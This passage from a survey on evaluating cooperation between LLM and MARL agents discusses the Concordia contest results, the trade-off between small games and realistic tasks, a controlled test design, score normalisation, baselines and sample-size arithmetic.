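Some cooperative skills, such as persuasion, are hard to test with card and cooking games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that applies Melting Pot's design to text. Agents bargain over fruit, agree on a pub, decide whether to strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, or play social dilemmas on a reality show. A simulated game master describes events and decides the result of each attempted action.

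Twenty-five teams entered. They developed their agents on public scenarios and then faced 14 new ones, in resident and visitor modes. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams submitted only the scaffold $f$ that turns an observation $o$ into a prompt:

$$\text{action} = \mathrm{LLM}(f(o)).$$

This rule prevents a team from winning by paying for a stronger model. But it also means the results compare scaffolds around one small model that is now well out of date, so they don't show how well current models cooperate.

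The average score was 0.43, where 0 and 1 are the theoretical minimum and maximum of each scenario. Only five agents did clearly better than a standard baseline, the "rational agent". Scores were roughly 0.1 to 0.2 lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that they had tuned their scaffolds to the public ones.

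Concordia is useful for comparing language-model agents with one another, but it can't compare them with MARL agents trained from random weights, because those agents can't talk.

### Small games or realistic tasks?

In a small game, a failure has few possible causes. Gessler and colleagues built separate kitchens for this reason, and they criticise Hanabi because it takes a lot of computation to train on and is hard to interpret. Researchers can also calculate the best possible play in a small game. The nine small games for language models exposed failures that a long game might have hidden. The small particle games did best in Tessera and colleagues' tests.

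Critics can reply that a failure in Cat & Dog doesn't show how often an agent would fail at work, where it could ask a question or correct a mistake. A language model may also recognise a textbook game. La Malfa and colleagues want environments that any type of agent can use and in which agents act at different times. The great majority of the roughly 110 benchmark papers they examined presented the environment as text, and they found only 22 works in a wider search that dealt explicitly with agents acting asynchronously. They also describe an opposing view, that most practical systems don't need such open environments because an orchestrator can direct the work.

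Realistic tasks make it hard to separate cooperation from other factors. When a team of coding agents fails, the cause may be a misunderstanding between agents, poor programming or a full context window. A team may also succeed for reasons unrelated to teamwork.

Small games and realistic tasks cannot replace each other, because a small game can identify a cause and a realistic task can show how much that cause matters. Researchers could connect them by checking whether failures in the small games predict failures in the larger tasks. Smith and colleagues took a first step by labelling each Concordia scenario, before the contest began, with the skills it seemed to need. Models that used these labels, along with the setting and the agent's role, predicted scores better than a constant guess did. A constant guess is easy to beat, but researchers could apply the same test to a collection of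 small games.

### A test for both kinds of agent

A fair comparison needs a game that gives both kinds of agent the same information and the same actions, though the format of the input can differ. A two-cook kitchen game with a hidden recipe would work. The MARL agent would receive a grid of numbers, and the language model would receive a written description. If one agent gets a route-planning program, the other should too.

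Researchers would first measure each agent under standard conditions, then change one thing at a time. In their survey of MARL, Hu and colleagues distinguish controlled changes from testing in a variety of environments. If an agent fails in a new game with new partners and new rewards, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure.

| What changes | For a MARL agent | For a prompted LLM agent |
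|---|---|---|
| Partner | Agents from other seeds, methods and research teams | Agents with other models, prompts and scaffolds |
| Task | New kitchen layout, then a new recipe | The same |
| Description | Relabelled colours or ingredients that play identical parts | New wording, story or order of actions |
| Team size | A third cook, if the network can accept one | A third cook, with the total token budget fixed and then with it raised |
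| Incentives | New training with individual rewards | New payoffs and a new stated goal |

Some partners should be hand-written programs of known skill, because they behave the same way in every study. The tests should also record how much practice each agent had. A MARL agent may have played a billion steps in the standard kitchen and a language model none, so the tests should score each agent on its first game with a new partner and again after a fixed number of games together.

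Tests of MARL agents should focus most on changes of partner and task, since an agent trained in one kitchen with familiar partners can be unable to cope with either. Tests of prompted agents should focus more on changes to the wording and the stated incentives, since ideally only the incentives affect the agents' choices. New partners matter for language models too, particularly when success depends on an arbitrary signal. Both kinds of agent should be retested when team size changes, MARL agents mainly because their inputs are fixed and their training is noisy, and language models because larger teams produce more messages.

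### Baselines, motives and sample sizes

Raw scores become easier to compare on a scale from random play to the best possible play:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{X - X_{\text{random}}}{X_{\text{best}} - X_{\text{random}}}.$$

The best policy for strangers may differ from the best policy for familiar partners. In Cat & Dog, for example, strangers can earn at most 5 points, while partners with a convention can earn 10. In a larger game where nobody can calculate the best policy, a carefully written program can be used as a reference point.

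Another baseline is a single agent that controls both cooks and sees what both see, with the same total budget of tokens or training steps. If it does no better than the team, divided control and private information hardly hurt the team's performance. If it does much better, the next step is to find out whether the team lacked information, skill or willingness.

Automating one side of an exchange between language models helps researchers tell whether a model is unwilling to share or unable to ask. Asking the model about the rules and payoffs can show whether it understood the game. A MARL agent's willingness to share depends on the reward it was trained on, so the equivalent experiment compares copies trained on individual rewards with copies trained on team rewards.

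The number of games determines how small a difference in average score a test can detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible in Hanabi when lost games count as zero, the standard error of an average over $g$ games is $10/\sqrt{g}$, or 5.8 points for three games, 1 point for 100 and 0.3 for 1,000. But more games can't make up for too few agents. Three training runs give three pairs, and each pair shares an agent with the other two, so even a thousand games per pair would leave only three independent runs.

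A paper should report the number of agents, seeds and games behind each result. For MARL agents, it should also report the training steps and any shaped rewards. For language models, it should report the exact model version, the full prompt and scaffold, the sampling temperature, the reasoning effort, and how the program handled illegal moves.

Changing one factor at a time keeps the number of games manageable. With three versions of each of the five factors, a researcher needs one standard condition and ten variations, or 1,100 games at 100 games each. Testing every combination would take 243 conditions and 24,300 games. However, changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Telling DeepSeek-R1 the Hanabi conventions raised its average score by 4.5 points with two players but by only 0.2 with three, so a researcher who tested this at only one team size would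 have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Testing a few combinations that match the intended use is worth the extra games.
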